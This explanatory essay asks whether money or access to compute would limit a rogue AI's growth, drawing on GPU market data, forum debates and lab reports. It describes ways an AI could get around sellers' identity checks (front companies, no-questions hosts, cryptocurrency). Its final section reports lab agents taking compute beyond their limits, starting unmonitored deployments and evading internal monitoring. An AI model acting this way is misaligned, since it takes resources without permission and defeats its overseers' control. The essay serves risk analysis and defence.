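# Is compute access or money the binding constraint on rogue AI?

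## What the dispute is about, and what a binding constraint is

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer or any operator. It would run on computing power, or compute, which is mostly time on specialised chips in data centres. It would need some compute to keep running, more to run copies of itself, and still more to train an improved version. Unless it stole this compute, it would have to rent it. People who study the danger disagree about what would hold it back. One view is that anyone with money can buy compute, so a rogue AI that could earn money could also grow. Another is that sellers, shortages and identity checks would stop it even if it had plenty of money. A third is that the main limit is neither money nor access to compute.

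The answer affects where defences should go. If money is the binding constraint, anything that cuts a rogue AI's income, such as better protection against fraud and extortion, limits how large it can grow. If compute access is the constraint, the vetting that cloud companies do of their customers already helps limit its growth, whether or not they have AI in mind.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) named the abilities involved autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself: earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from cybercrime; turn that income or other assets into more computing power; install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy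 is failing and switch to another. The researchers left out escaping from the developer because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody leaked or stole the weights.

The paper treats making money and turning money into compute as separate abilities, and a system could be good at one and bad at the other. Its tests covered little of the step from money to compute. Two of the twelve tasks used rented Amazon servers. In one, the agent had to install a small open model, and in the other it had to download a model and retrain it to handle longer texts. The researchers gave the agent a working Amazon account for both. Their agents often failed to open accounts even with email providers, and for most tasks the researchers supplied the credentials so that they could test other steps. Those agents ran on GPT-4 and an early Claude and managed only the easiest tasks, so their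 results are weak evidence about agents three years later. But because the agents already had an account, the server tasks did not test whether a seller would accept them as customers, which is half of what the dispute is about.

### What there is to rent, and from whom

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and most published rental prices are for one model, Nvidia's H100. They are rented by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, which describes futures contracts on GPU rental, treats 730 GPU-hours as a month's use of one chip.

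GPUs come in servers, or nodes, that usually hold eight of them. A cluster is many nodes joined by fast links so that they can work on one task. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, use a cluster of 1,024 H100s, or 128 nodes, as their typical example. The links matter for training because the GPUs routinely all send each other their results at the same moment. A typical H100 node has 3,200 gigabits per second of bandwidth for that traffic alone, compared with 200 to 400 for the ordinary network that connects it to storage and the internet. Sixty-four GPUs scattered among eight unconnected owners are therefore a poor substitute for a 64-GPU cluster if the buyer wants to train a large model, though they may work well for running separate copies of a model that fits on one node.

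Three kinds of company rent out GPUs. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Patel and Nishball found that they charged a marked premium. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs. CoreWeave was by far the largest in 2024, followed by Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda, and then a couple of dozen small firms. Marketplaces let many owners offer their GPUs and generally own none themselves. Analysys Mason's *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* puts Vast.ai in this class, and SF Compute runs a marketplace for whole clusters where buyers can resell what they have booked.

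Rental terms also vary. *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*, a page from Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, lists the main ones. On-demand customers pay by the second and make no commitment. Spot customers rent servers that would otherwise be idle, often at a large discount, but Amazon may interrupt their work. Customers who commit for one or three years pay less than the on-demand rate.

GPUs are also rented under private contracts, in which buyer and seller agree a price for months or years, often with part of the money paid in advance. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (April 2026) reports that most GPU rental is on contracts of six months or longer, and that most large neoclouds prefer at least a year. Some AI companies sign for four or five years and for tens of thousands of GPUs at a time. Short rentals are often leftover capacity, though some firms, including Runpod and Lambda,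 make a business of them. SemiAnalysis is a chip-industry research firm that sells price data and helps AI companies find GPUs, so it has both inside knowledge of the market and a commercial interest in it. If its account is right, publicly posted prices cover the smaller part of the market.

### Why two prices for the same chip can both be right

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported two hourly prices for an H100 in mid-October 2026, $2.74 and $3.53. The lower price came from an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, which gives more weight to bigger deals. The higher was the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers. EconoTimes warned against comparing them directly because the data and time windows differ, but some gap is to be expected because large customers negotiate. BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of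 AI Compute Markets* notes that listed prices rarely match what such customers pay.

Indices also differ in whose prices they include. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft methodology, covers advertised on-demand rates for a single H100 and excludes hyperscalers. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a blend of hyperscaler, neocloud, marketplace and surveyed contract prices, with hyperscalers given the most weight.

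Price trends can also differ with the length of the rental. SemiAnalysis put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of nearly 40%. Over the same months, its composite index fell slightly, from $2.84 to $2.80, even though it was listing on-demand H100s as sold out by February. This is partly because on-demand sellers tend to keep their prices fixed for long stretches, so a surge in demand fills their machines well before they raise prices, and there may be none left to rent at the posted rate.

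For these reasons a GPU price means little without its index, its term and its date.

### Money, access and the smaller of the two

A constraint binds if loosening it a little would let the buyer get more. For a buyer of compute, the relation is

compute obtained = min(*M*/*p*, *A*)

where *M* is the money available, *p* is the price per GPU-hour, and *A* is the number of GPU-hours that sellers will supply to this buyer, at this size of order, by this date. *M*/*p* is what the buyer can pay for. The buyer ends up with whichever quantity is smaller.

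At the March 2026 one-year contract price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, a rogue AI with $100,000 a month could buy about 42,550 GPU-hours, or about 58 GPUs running for all 730 hours of the month. If sellers would let it rent 200 GPUs, money is the binding constraint, and another $10,000 a month would add nearly six more. Access is the binding constraint if sellers would let it rent only eight, a single node. It would then spend under $14,000 of its monthly budget, and doubling that budget would not get it any more GPUs.

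The binding constraint therefore depends on the buyer's budget as well as the market. If 200 GPUs are on offer at that price, money is the limit for budgets up to about $343,000 a month, and access is the limit above that. Access binds for any buyer with enough money, so people who disagree about rogue AI may simply be assuming different budgets.

The result also depends on which price is used. At the advertised median of $3.53 from October 2026, the same $100,000 pays for 39 GPUs instead of 58. The contract price of $2.35 is cheaper, but for terms of three months or longer SemiAnalysis assumes that the buyer pays a quarter in advance. A year of 58 GPUs at that price comes to about $1.2 million, so the buyer would need about $300,000 upfront. A rogue AI that earned $100,000 a month and had no savings could afford the monthly rent but not the advance payment.

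*A* needs the most care of these terms, because it varies with the buyer, the size of the order and the date. Amazon's cloud gives a small example of each.

Part of it is standing, meaning whatever makes a seller willing to serve a particular buyer, such as identity, credit, history or relationships. AWS limits how many servers each account may run, and its *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* tells customers who hit the limit to request a higher one. For the "P" family of servers, which includes the H100 machines, a new account starts with a limit of zero that grows with use, according to an answer to *Cloudformation for AMI with GPU fails with vCPU limit of 0?* on Amazon's user forum. Two customers with the same amount of money can therefore face different values of *A* at the same time.

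The size of a request matters because, according to another forum answer, under *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests*, Amazon approves small increases automatically but reviews large ones, and may reject them if the customer's purpose is unclear. These are users' accounts, not Amazon's stated policy, though such behavior is ordinary for a seller worried about unpaid bills. Small orders can also be refused. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2026 that some of the biggest neoclouds had stopped selling single nodes.

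Even a customer in good standing and well within its limit may not get servers on the date it wants them. Amazon can return an error message meaning that it has no machines of the requested kind available at the moment. It advises waiting a few minutes and trying again, or asking for fewer servers at a time, such as making three requests for five instead of one request for fifteen.

### High prices, refusals, and what lies between

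If a seller will supply as many GPUs as a buyer wants, but at ten times last year's price, the buyer is limited only by money. If the seller refuses at any price, the limit is access. The hard cases are those in which the seller refuses today's offer but would accept a better one, or the same one next month.

A buyer who can't find chips at the posted price may be able to get them by offering more. During the squeeze of early 2026, SemiAnalysis described customers fighting to pay $14 an hour for spot rental of Nvidia's newer B200 chip on AWS. Suppose a buyer with $100,000 a month has found no H100s at $2.35 but can get B200s at $14. It can rent nearly ten of them. That is far fewer chips than it planned for, though they are better ones, and more money would get it more, so money is the binding constraint. In the formula, *A* should therefore be measured at the highest price the buyer can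 pay, not the posted price. Otherwise, an out-of-date price list would be mistaken for a lack of access.

Similarly, a customer who finds no compute available on demand today may be able to book some for next month, and if the customer can wait, the refusal was only a delay. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML* describes a booking system in which customers reserve between one and 64 servers, or up to 512 GPUs, as much as eight weeks ahead and for as long as six months. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* explains that the price of each offer depends on supply and demand at the time. But in April 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote that buyers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. A rogue AI content to grow over years could wait that long, but a five-month wait would amount to a refusal for one that had to move before somebody switched off the machines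 it was running on.

The test in any such case is whether more money alone would get more compute in time. "In time" means by the buyer's own deadline, so a queue that only inconveniences one buyer can stop another from getting the compute it needs. "Alone" rules out cases where the buyer would also need something it can't quickly buy, such as a credit record or years of dealing with the same supplier. Paying a middleman who has those things still counts as using money alone, so if a large enough fee to a reseller would get the GPUs, that fee is part of *p*.

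## The case that money is enough

If some seller or middleman will always sell compute to a rogue AI at a price it can afford, access is never the binding constraint, and the AI can grow as fast as its income allows. This view requires only that some cloud companies serve a rogue AI, knowingly or not, and people who hold it doubt that anybody could stop all of them.

The simplest version of this argument is in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024) by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at CeSIA, an AI safety centre in Paris. To copy itself, he wrote, an AI would have to open a new account with Amazon's cloud, pay for a server, install its weights there and start the process again. He named the ability to pay for cloud GPUs as one of the main variables. If a GPU costs $1 an hour and the AI can earn that much without interruption, it covers its own costs.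 Segerie expected something like exponential growth to follow, though he thought the number of copies would probably level off.

The one-dollar figure was only an illustration, but it was close to the cheapest rates that August, when the newsletter Latent Space found short H100 rentals at $1 to $2 an hour. Segerie's bigger simplification was to list the account among the steps and then ask only about the money, as though anyone who could pay could also open an account. New Amazon accounts reportedly start with a limit of zero on the servers that include H100s, which makes Amazon an awkward example for him. His argument works better with less demanding sellers, and the comments under his post were partly about whether there are enough of them.

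### The exchange in the comments

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, was one of Segerie's critics (*All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*). He expected rogue AIs to live on the fringes of society with far less compute than the leading labs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that they would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has ever had. Ngo answered that more labour would make them easier to detect and shut down. He asked whether Greenblatt was picturing AIs that made their money from crime and bought compute legitimately. He thought the crime would be hard to stop, but "the 'paying for compute' part is relatively easy to stop."

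In terms of the formula min(*M*/*p*, *A*), Ngo was saying that defenders could keep *A* low even if they could do little about *M*, but he did not explain how. Elsewhere in the thread he said that a group of AIs using millions of dollars of compute would in effect be a large criminal organisation, and that there would be many ways to detect and suppress it.

Hjalmar Wijk, who does threat modelling and risk assessment at METR, which ran the 2023 tests of ARA, gave the fullest reply. He assumes that the AIs already have money, but says they would still have to get GPUs, set them up and maintain them unless a cloud company did that, and evade anyone trying to shut them down.

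Wijk thought the first of these could be done in many ways, none of which required superhuman ability. Untracked GPUs, both gaming cards and data-centre chips such as the H100, were spread around the world, and he wrote that he could buy or rent them from many different places with very little "know your customer" (KYC) checking, in which sellers verify a customer's identity before serving them. An AI that could also get people or companies to buy on its behalf would be extremely hard to cut off altogether. If the United States and its allies restricted sales, some other country might keep looser rules, perhaps to attract AI developers who disliked the restrictions. He expected that the AIs could find hosting companies that asked few questions, and that small installations would be hard to track down because running a model does not take much power.

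Greenblatt was unsure whether a rogue AI would do better to get its compute legally or illegally, but he doubted that the legal route would be easy to block, because defenders would have to stop people from buying or renting ordinary eight-GPU servers. Another commenter reported renting three eight-GPU H100 servers the week before without any know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

Three such servers hold 24 H100s. Running them for a month would take 17,520 GPU-hours, or about $17,500 to $35,000 at the low rates of August 2024. The evidence is one person's report from a period when H100 prices were falling and sellers wanted customers. The renter was human, but that may matter less than it seems, because a seller who asks for no identity documents can't use them to tell a person from an AI. The report is better evidence about renting a few servers than about expanding, because the commenter did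 not try to rent thirty servers or to keep them after a complaint.

Segerie also told Ngo that even if cloud companies adopted identity checks (KYC), an AI that could hide on laptops and get help from some humans would be very hard to remove completely.

### What the argument needs to be true

The argument requires many sellers who decide independently. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis described a buyers' market in which around a hundred GPU clouds competed for mostly the same customers. There are more GPU owners than clouds, because some platforms let other owners sell through them. Patel and Nishball describe platforms that help with setup and procurement for hosts who want to own GPUs but have never run or marketed a cluster.

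Having many sellers helps a buyer a great deal if the sellers decide independently. If each of 100 sellers has a 95% chance of refusing a rogue AI, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. If the order is so large that only five sellers can fill it, the chance falls to about 23%. These refusal rates are invented, but they illustrate why making most sellers careful does little to stop a small order and more to stop a large one. If all 100 sellers used the same blacklist, or the same firm to check identities, a buyer refused by one would probably be refused by all.

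Not every seller wants small customers, either. According to Tom's Hardware's *Craigslist for GPU clusters launches*, some offers on one listings site required a rental of between 12 and 104 weeks. One of the longest was for at least 256 H100s and cost about as much as buying the cards, or about $10 million at the article's estimate of $40,000 each. Patel and Nishball note that brokers, who match buyers with owners for a fee, also tend to involve more human contact than a marketplace does. So fewer sellers would deal with a small, anonymous buyer than a count of sellers suggests, even if there are still enough for Wijk's purposes.

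The chips also have to be interchangeable. They nearly are when the AI is running separate copies of a model that fits on one server, so it could rent from any willing provider and move if it had to. But scattered servers can't replace a cluster for training a large model, and a very large model may need several servers just to run. Greenblatt guessed that a single copy of a future model would need eight to twelve.

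The case also assumes that small purchases don't stand out. A month of one H100 node cost less than $14,000 at the contract price of March 2026, an unremarkable amount for a start-up or a university laboratory to spend. A buyer who wants hundreds of GPUs from one seller, however, will usually have to negotiate and explain who it is. It could place many small orders instead, but each extra account is another that somebody might notice, and the total spending would still grow towards the millions of dollars at which Ngo expected detection.

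Finally, the argument assumes that one willing seller is enough. That is true for survival, because if ninety-nine sellers refuse and the hundredth rents out one node, one copy of a model that fits on a node can run there. Growth depends on *A*, the total number of GPUs that all willing sellers will supply. If the only willing seller were a marketplace host with two servers, a rogue AI could keep running but could not grow beyond those servers unless its money brought in other sellers.

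### How much its defenders claim

Wijk accepted most of these limits. He agreed that the world could restrict the scale of rogue AIs and shut them out of most of the GPU supply, and he thought their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips with more care. He said it would be surprising if rogue AIs could compete with legitimate organisations that had many more GPUs, unless something such as regulation held those organisations back. He also said he was not predicting that they could claim 5% or more of all GPUs, or enough to rival a well-resourced legitimate buyer. But he argued that roughly human-level rogue AIs might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted effort.

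This leaves Wijk closer to Ngo than their first remarks suggest. Ngo was interested in whether rogue AIs could matter while the leading labs raced ahead, and for that purpose keeping them small is nearly as good as stopping them. Wijk was interested in whether anyone could get rid of them. Both could be right if a rogue AI with money can always find a few servers but never ten thousand.

Greenblatt and Ngo still disagree about whether a small foothold is worth worrying about, which depends on what everyone else is doing. Greenblatt was concerned about a world in which the labs slow down because the risks have become obvious. A rogue AI would then no longer have to match their pace, and even a modest amount of compute could let it catch up. He guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development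 could also throttle rogue AIs. Greenblatt put the chance of this at perhaps 60%, but suspected that cutting them off fully might be considerably harder than slowing down the labs.

### The assumption in later work

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, published two years after the exchange, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail how an AI might pay for its own operation. Their self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep running, with no continuing human involvement. It need not have escaped, since a developer might release one deliberately, for profit or as an experiment. They argue that such agents could exist soon.

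The agent earns money through online work or trading, and the earning loop sustains itself when

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

over some period, such as a week. Every term on the right is a cost. An agent that meets the condition can afford to continue, but the condition has no term for a seller who declines to serve it.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that only covers its own costs still depends on a particular host or on an account that requires an identity. Shutting down that host or account disables the agent, however much money it has. They propose a replication loop to solve this. Once the agent has saved enough, it rents more servers, sends copies of its code and settings to them, and treats each copy as disposable. The line of copies survives if new ones start faster than others can shut them down.

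But a new server usually needs an account too, and having many accounts protects the agent when one closes without helping it open another. Suppose providers shut down four of its servers a month, and it can afford to start ten but sellers will accept only three. It will shrink even though it has money left. In the model, access therefore affects how quickly new copies start, which Qu and colleagues do not estimate.

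An agent is not a legal person and would have trouble using a bank, so the case that money is enough relies partly on cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency wallet belongs to whoever holds its keys. The evidence that an agent could buy services this way consists of two examples of companies that accept cryptocurrency for the use of language models, and a more general reference to "emerging" cloud services that accept it for computing. However, a company can accept cryptocurrency and still ask who is paying.

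Their agent may also need much less compute of its own than the rogue AI in the 2024 thread. If it pays another company each time it uses a model, it can run the rest of its software on an ordinary cheap server. Replication then costs less, but the agent depends on the model company's willingness to serve it. A rogue AI that runs its own weights avoids that dependence but has to find GPUs.

Qu and colleagues ran no experiments. They list the main technical obstacles as earning money reliably, working for long periods without accumulating errors, and adapting safely, but they omit the problem of getting a seller to accept the agent. Their evidence on income is thin. One example is an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is $1.19 an hour before costs, slightly more than Segerie's hypothetical GPU costs and about half the March 2026 contract price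 of a real H100. They also cite a 2.5% success rate from the 2025 results of the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance-style projects. Completing a project is only part of running a business, but if agents get much better at such work, a shortage of income will become a weaker objection, and the case will depend more on the untested step of turning money into compute. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, takes a more empirical approach, using a suite of tests to measure the abilities that replication requires.

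Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments could not fully prevent such agents, because an agent could spread itself across providers and countries and fund itself without a bank. They conclude that central control affects how common the agents are but not whether they exist, which is close to Wijk's position. They also suggest that providers watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental, and that sensitive services check whether a customer is human. Both measures work by restricting access, so they would be worth adopting only if sellers can limit what an agent can buy with its money.

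## The case that access to compute is the harder limit

A rogue AI with plenty of money would still be short of compute if chip owners refused to let it use their chips. Chips are easier to withhold than most other things an AI needs, because they sit in buildings where their owners can cut the power. Model weights are harder to withhold because nobody can recall every copy once they are on the internet.

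*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), whose 19 authors include Ngo, sets out the theory behind this view. It argues that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or talent because it is excludable, quantifiable and detectable, and because very few companies can make the chips. The paper is mainly about how governments could regulate AI developers, but much of the argument also applies to rogue AIs.

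### What the owner of a chip can do

AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever possesses them can stop other people from using them. Anyone who wants to use them must possess them or rent them from someone who does. Sastry and colleagues accept that hackers may get in, but say that owners who notice them can easily expel them. Exclusion is even easier when chips are rented, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a company that sells a chip gives up control of it. In the formula min(*M*/*p*, *A*), *A* can therefore fall to zero after the customer has paid.

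Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggest that cloud companies use this power to help enforce AI regulation. One of their examples is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, which is close to a description of a rogue AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such control by cloud companies as "currently deployable". Chips with built-in networking limits would stop buyers from combining them into large clusters, but the paper rates these as speculative.

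However, a seller may not want to refuse a customer even when it can. Sastry and colleagues would prefer not to leave these decisions to cloud companies, because the profit motive encourages them to grant too much access. Heim and colleagues add that many countries would have to adopt their scheme, or AI work would move to places with weaker oversight, a problem Wijk also pointed to.

Compute is also easy to measure. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much each customer uses. Heim and colleagues think companies could probably also tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, mostly from data they already have. More detailed checks would currently require access to the customer's code and data. A cloud company could therefore notice an unknown customer training an enormous model, but it would have far more trouble noticing that a model running on a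 single rented node had no human in charge.

Detection has a similar limit. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, and needs a large data centre. One eight-GPU server draws about 10 kilowatts, which is why Wijk thought rogue AIs could run small installations in ordinary office buildings. Sastry and colleagues largely agree. They say the computers running individual copies of a model are extremely difficult to find, and they recommend leaving small-scale compute out of regulation.

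One threshold they discuss is 10^26 operations, from a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. On their assumptions about an H100's speed in practice, that many operations would take about 94 million GPU-hours, which would cost $220 million at the March 2026 contract price. A rogue AI spending $100,000 a month would need about 180 years to pay for that much compute.

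### Few makers, many sellers

The fourth property is that the supply chain is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. New suppliers find it very hard to enter and existing ones can't expand quickly, so even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets had to wait months or years for large orders. This is the paper's best evidence that money isn't enough, though it concerns huge orders during a shortage.

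A government that controls TSMC's or Nvidia's sales can decide which companies get new chips, but that alone won't determine which customers a small neocloud accepts when it rents them out.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by then at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its power relative to an H100. The other 29% would be about 5.8 million. Some of that isn't for rent, but a rogue AI that wanted 1,000 GPUs would need less than 0.02% of it. The share outside the five is shrinking, though, which supports the case that access is the harder limit.

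### Keeping up with the labs

Ngo's main argument in the 2024 thread was that to stay relevant, rogue AIs would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading labs while hiding from the authorities and using far fewer chips. He compared worrying about them to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to invent something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. North Korea could be a problem, but it would fall further and further behind. Greenblatt agreed that the gap in compute was probably an issue for rogue AIs.

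A rogue AI would probably have far less compute than the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million, all with wide margins of error. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, a rogue AI with $100,000 a month could rent 58 H100s, so OpenAI had about 30,000 times as much compute. Renting a fleet of OpenAI's size at that rate would cost about $3 billion a month. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, and if that growth continued, the rogue AI would have to quadruple its own compute every year to keep the ratio from growing.

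Earning more doesn't necessarily help. If *S* is the total number of GPU-hours for sale, then a buyer's share of supply is

(*M*/*p*)/*S* = *M*/(*pS*)

Total spending on compute is *pS*, so a buyer's share of compute equals its share of spending. If supply is fixed and every buyer's budget doubles, the price doubles and nobody's share changes. A rogue AI that doubled its income while the labs tripled theirs would have more money but a smaller share of compute. Something like this may have happened to ordinary buyers in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, and demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause of tight supply and a rise of about 30% in GPU prices.

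This is a good reason to expect rogue AIs to stay small, but it is partly an argument about money. If price alone decides who gets compute, a buyer with a small share has less money than its rivals. Access is the limit only if a rogue AI with a lab's budget would get less compute than the lab. That seems likely for very large deals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, from xAI for up to $15 billion a year. xAI was willing to rent to a competitor, but it is hard to see it signing such a contract with a buyer it couldn't identify.

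How much a small share of compute matters depends on whether the danger comes from relative or absolute capability, as Sastry and colleagues point out. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. The compute used to train the largest models has grown faster, by about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A rogue AI on a fixed budget could therefore become more capable every year and still fall further behind the leading labs. If it needs only a fixed level of capability to do serious harm, it may still reach that level, and the labs' stronger models would then help only if people used them for defence.

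The efficiency gains may also be smaller for a rogue AI than for a lab. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates for 2017 to 2023. Discovering such innovations also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other research used more of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 than final training runs did.

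One reply to Ngo was that AIs good at hacking could steal the labs' progress. They wouldn't have to repeat the labs' experiments, but they would still need compute to run what they stole. If Greenblatt was right that one copy of a future model would need eight to twelve servers, a budget of $100,000 a month wouldn't be enough to run a single copy, because it pays for only about seven servers.

Greenblatt expected rogue AIs to have a vast supply of AI labour, but he conceded that the labs would have it too, as they now do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026.

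Competition from legitimate AI businesses could also reduce a rogue AI's profits. Another commenter in the thread argued that companies running similar agents would push down the price of AI work, or push up the price of compute, until the two were equal. A rogue AI that earned its money legally would then have nothing to spend on more copies, though income from theft or extortion might fall less.

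### Rohlf's objections, two years on

The security researcher Rohlf (*AI Replication*, October 2024) examined three ways an AI might get the resources to replicate: legal work, crime, and breaking into other people's machines. He concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

He thought that legal work, such as freelance writing or finding software flaws for a reward, would probably pay for running and fine-tuning a model, but not for training a new one. The claim about running and fine-tuning looks stronger now. METR (2026) found that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, so they can do much more of the work that people pay for.

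The cost of training remains a serious obstacle. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for training GPT-4, which is about 19 million GPU-hours, or $44 million at the March 2026 contract price. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since GPT-4 came out in 2023, an equally capable model would now cost under $2 million to train. But a rogue AI able to earn that much would almost certainly already be better than GPT-4, so it would gain little by training such a model.

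Rohlf took crime more seriously as a source of funds, and doubted that the prospect of arrest would deter an AI. He put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, and thought regular income on that scale could in theory pay for training. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, nine such ransoms would cover a training run the size of GPT-4's. He also cited estimates that North Korea stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. At the same rate, even $1 billion a year would rent fewer than 50,000 H100s, under 3% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

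Rohlf does not discuss whether anyone would rent such a buyer a cluster. The buyer would need about 8,500 H100s working together to finish a GPT-4-sized run in three months, and very few companies can supply that many. Training across scattered machines may eventually remove this obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but these models are small by current standards.

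Rohlf's doubts about hacking have held up least well. He wrote that no existing model could find and reliably exploit flaws in distant systems, which an AI can't study closely. In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), small open models copied themselves between machines on hardware that rents for $1 to $8 an hour, though the most capable models may need much more. Rohlf also trusted companies to isolate their agents from other systems, but Pistillo and colleagues report a series of real incidents in 2026, the first of their kind, in which AI companies partly lost control of agents they were using internally.

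After breaking into computers, a rogue AI also has to avoid being evicted from them. METR found that agents were significantly weaker at stealth and at anticipating adversaries. Most of the computers a rogue AI could break into would also be of little use for running a large model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were AI chips for data centres. This weakens a suggestion in the 2024 thread that a rogue AI good at hacking might control most of the internet and so have more compute than the labs.

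Rohlf's distinction between running a model and training one has therefore held up better than his doubts about what AIs can do. He was a sceptic, but like Segerie, he assumed that an AI with enough money could buy the compute it needed.

### Where the two sides part

The two sides mostly disagree about a rogue AI that wants more than a few servers but far less than a lab has.

One disagreement is over whether sellers in a shortage raise their prices or hold them steady and ration supply, through waiting lists or by serving favoured customers first. The long waits of early 2024 suggest rationing, while the price rises of 2026 suggest that sellers raise prices instead, though they can do both at once.

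They also disagree about how much an AI's lack of an identity or business history matters. Wijk considered this a practical problem that an AI could solve with a front company and some hired people. That may work with a seller who wants only a valid payment, but it is less likely to satisfy one who is committing thousands of GPUs for a year and needs to know that the customer will keep paying throughout.

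Refusal by every reputable seller would make access the binding constraint on a rogue AI only if resellers also refused or couldn't get the chips themselves. Chinese companies offer a partial test of whether money can overcome this kind of exclusion, since they had plenty of money but US export controls barred them from buying the best chips.

Much of the rest depends on scale. A few refusals would hardly matter to a buyer looking for eight H100s, but they may stop one that wants 8,500 in a single cluster.

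## The case that neither is the main limit

A rogue AI that wants thousands of GPUs may not need to find a seller, because its developer already has them and the AI would be running on the developer's machines from the start. If it could use some of them for its own purposes, it would need neither money nor anyone's approval. Arguments about money and access usually overlook this because they treat the AI as a customer. An AI trying to avoid notice might also take much less compute than it could get, since every extra GPU would make it more likely to be found. These arguments tend to assume that it would take as much as possible.

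### Using the developer's own machines

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 looked at how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use their most advanced models internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that agents at the four companies could launch a minimal "rogue deployment" and had a motive to do so. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that operates by itself without any human knowing about it.

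The most likely motive was a shortage of compute. Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, explains that models usually have to finish their tasks within a compute limit, and that training strongly rewards them for appearing to succeed. Extra compute is therefore useful to an agent even if it is not trying to escape. In one of his examples, the account a Claude model was supposed to use for a task had run out of credit, so it found a free model online and used that instead.

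David Rein, a red-teamer (someone who tests defences by attacking them), spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil Claude. He found that an agent working for an employee might be able to start a small, unmonitored computing job big enough to run about one copy of a leading model. At all four companies, agents could get roughly as much compute as the employees they worked for.

One copy could be worth a lot. If Greenblatt was right that one copy of a future model would need eight to twelve servers, renting them at the March 2026 contract price would cost $110,000 to $165,000 a month. Yet those servers would provide less than 0.01% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

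Agents were much worse at earning that kind of money. In another test that Wiblin describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four attempts. Four short runs with one model are weak evidence, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that in May 2026 an agent could more easily take compute from its developer than earn enough to rent it.

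Keeping the compute would have been harder. Rein thought that Anthropic's monitoring could easily miss any one rogue action, but that an agent would need to take many to achieve anything, and that Anthropic would catch it within days or at most weeks. The company could then undo most of what the agent had done. Agents were also poor judges of how to stay hidden. Rein put together 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models barely beat chance at telling which were effective.

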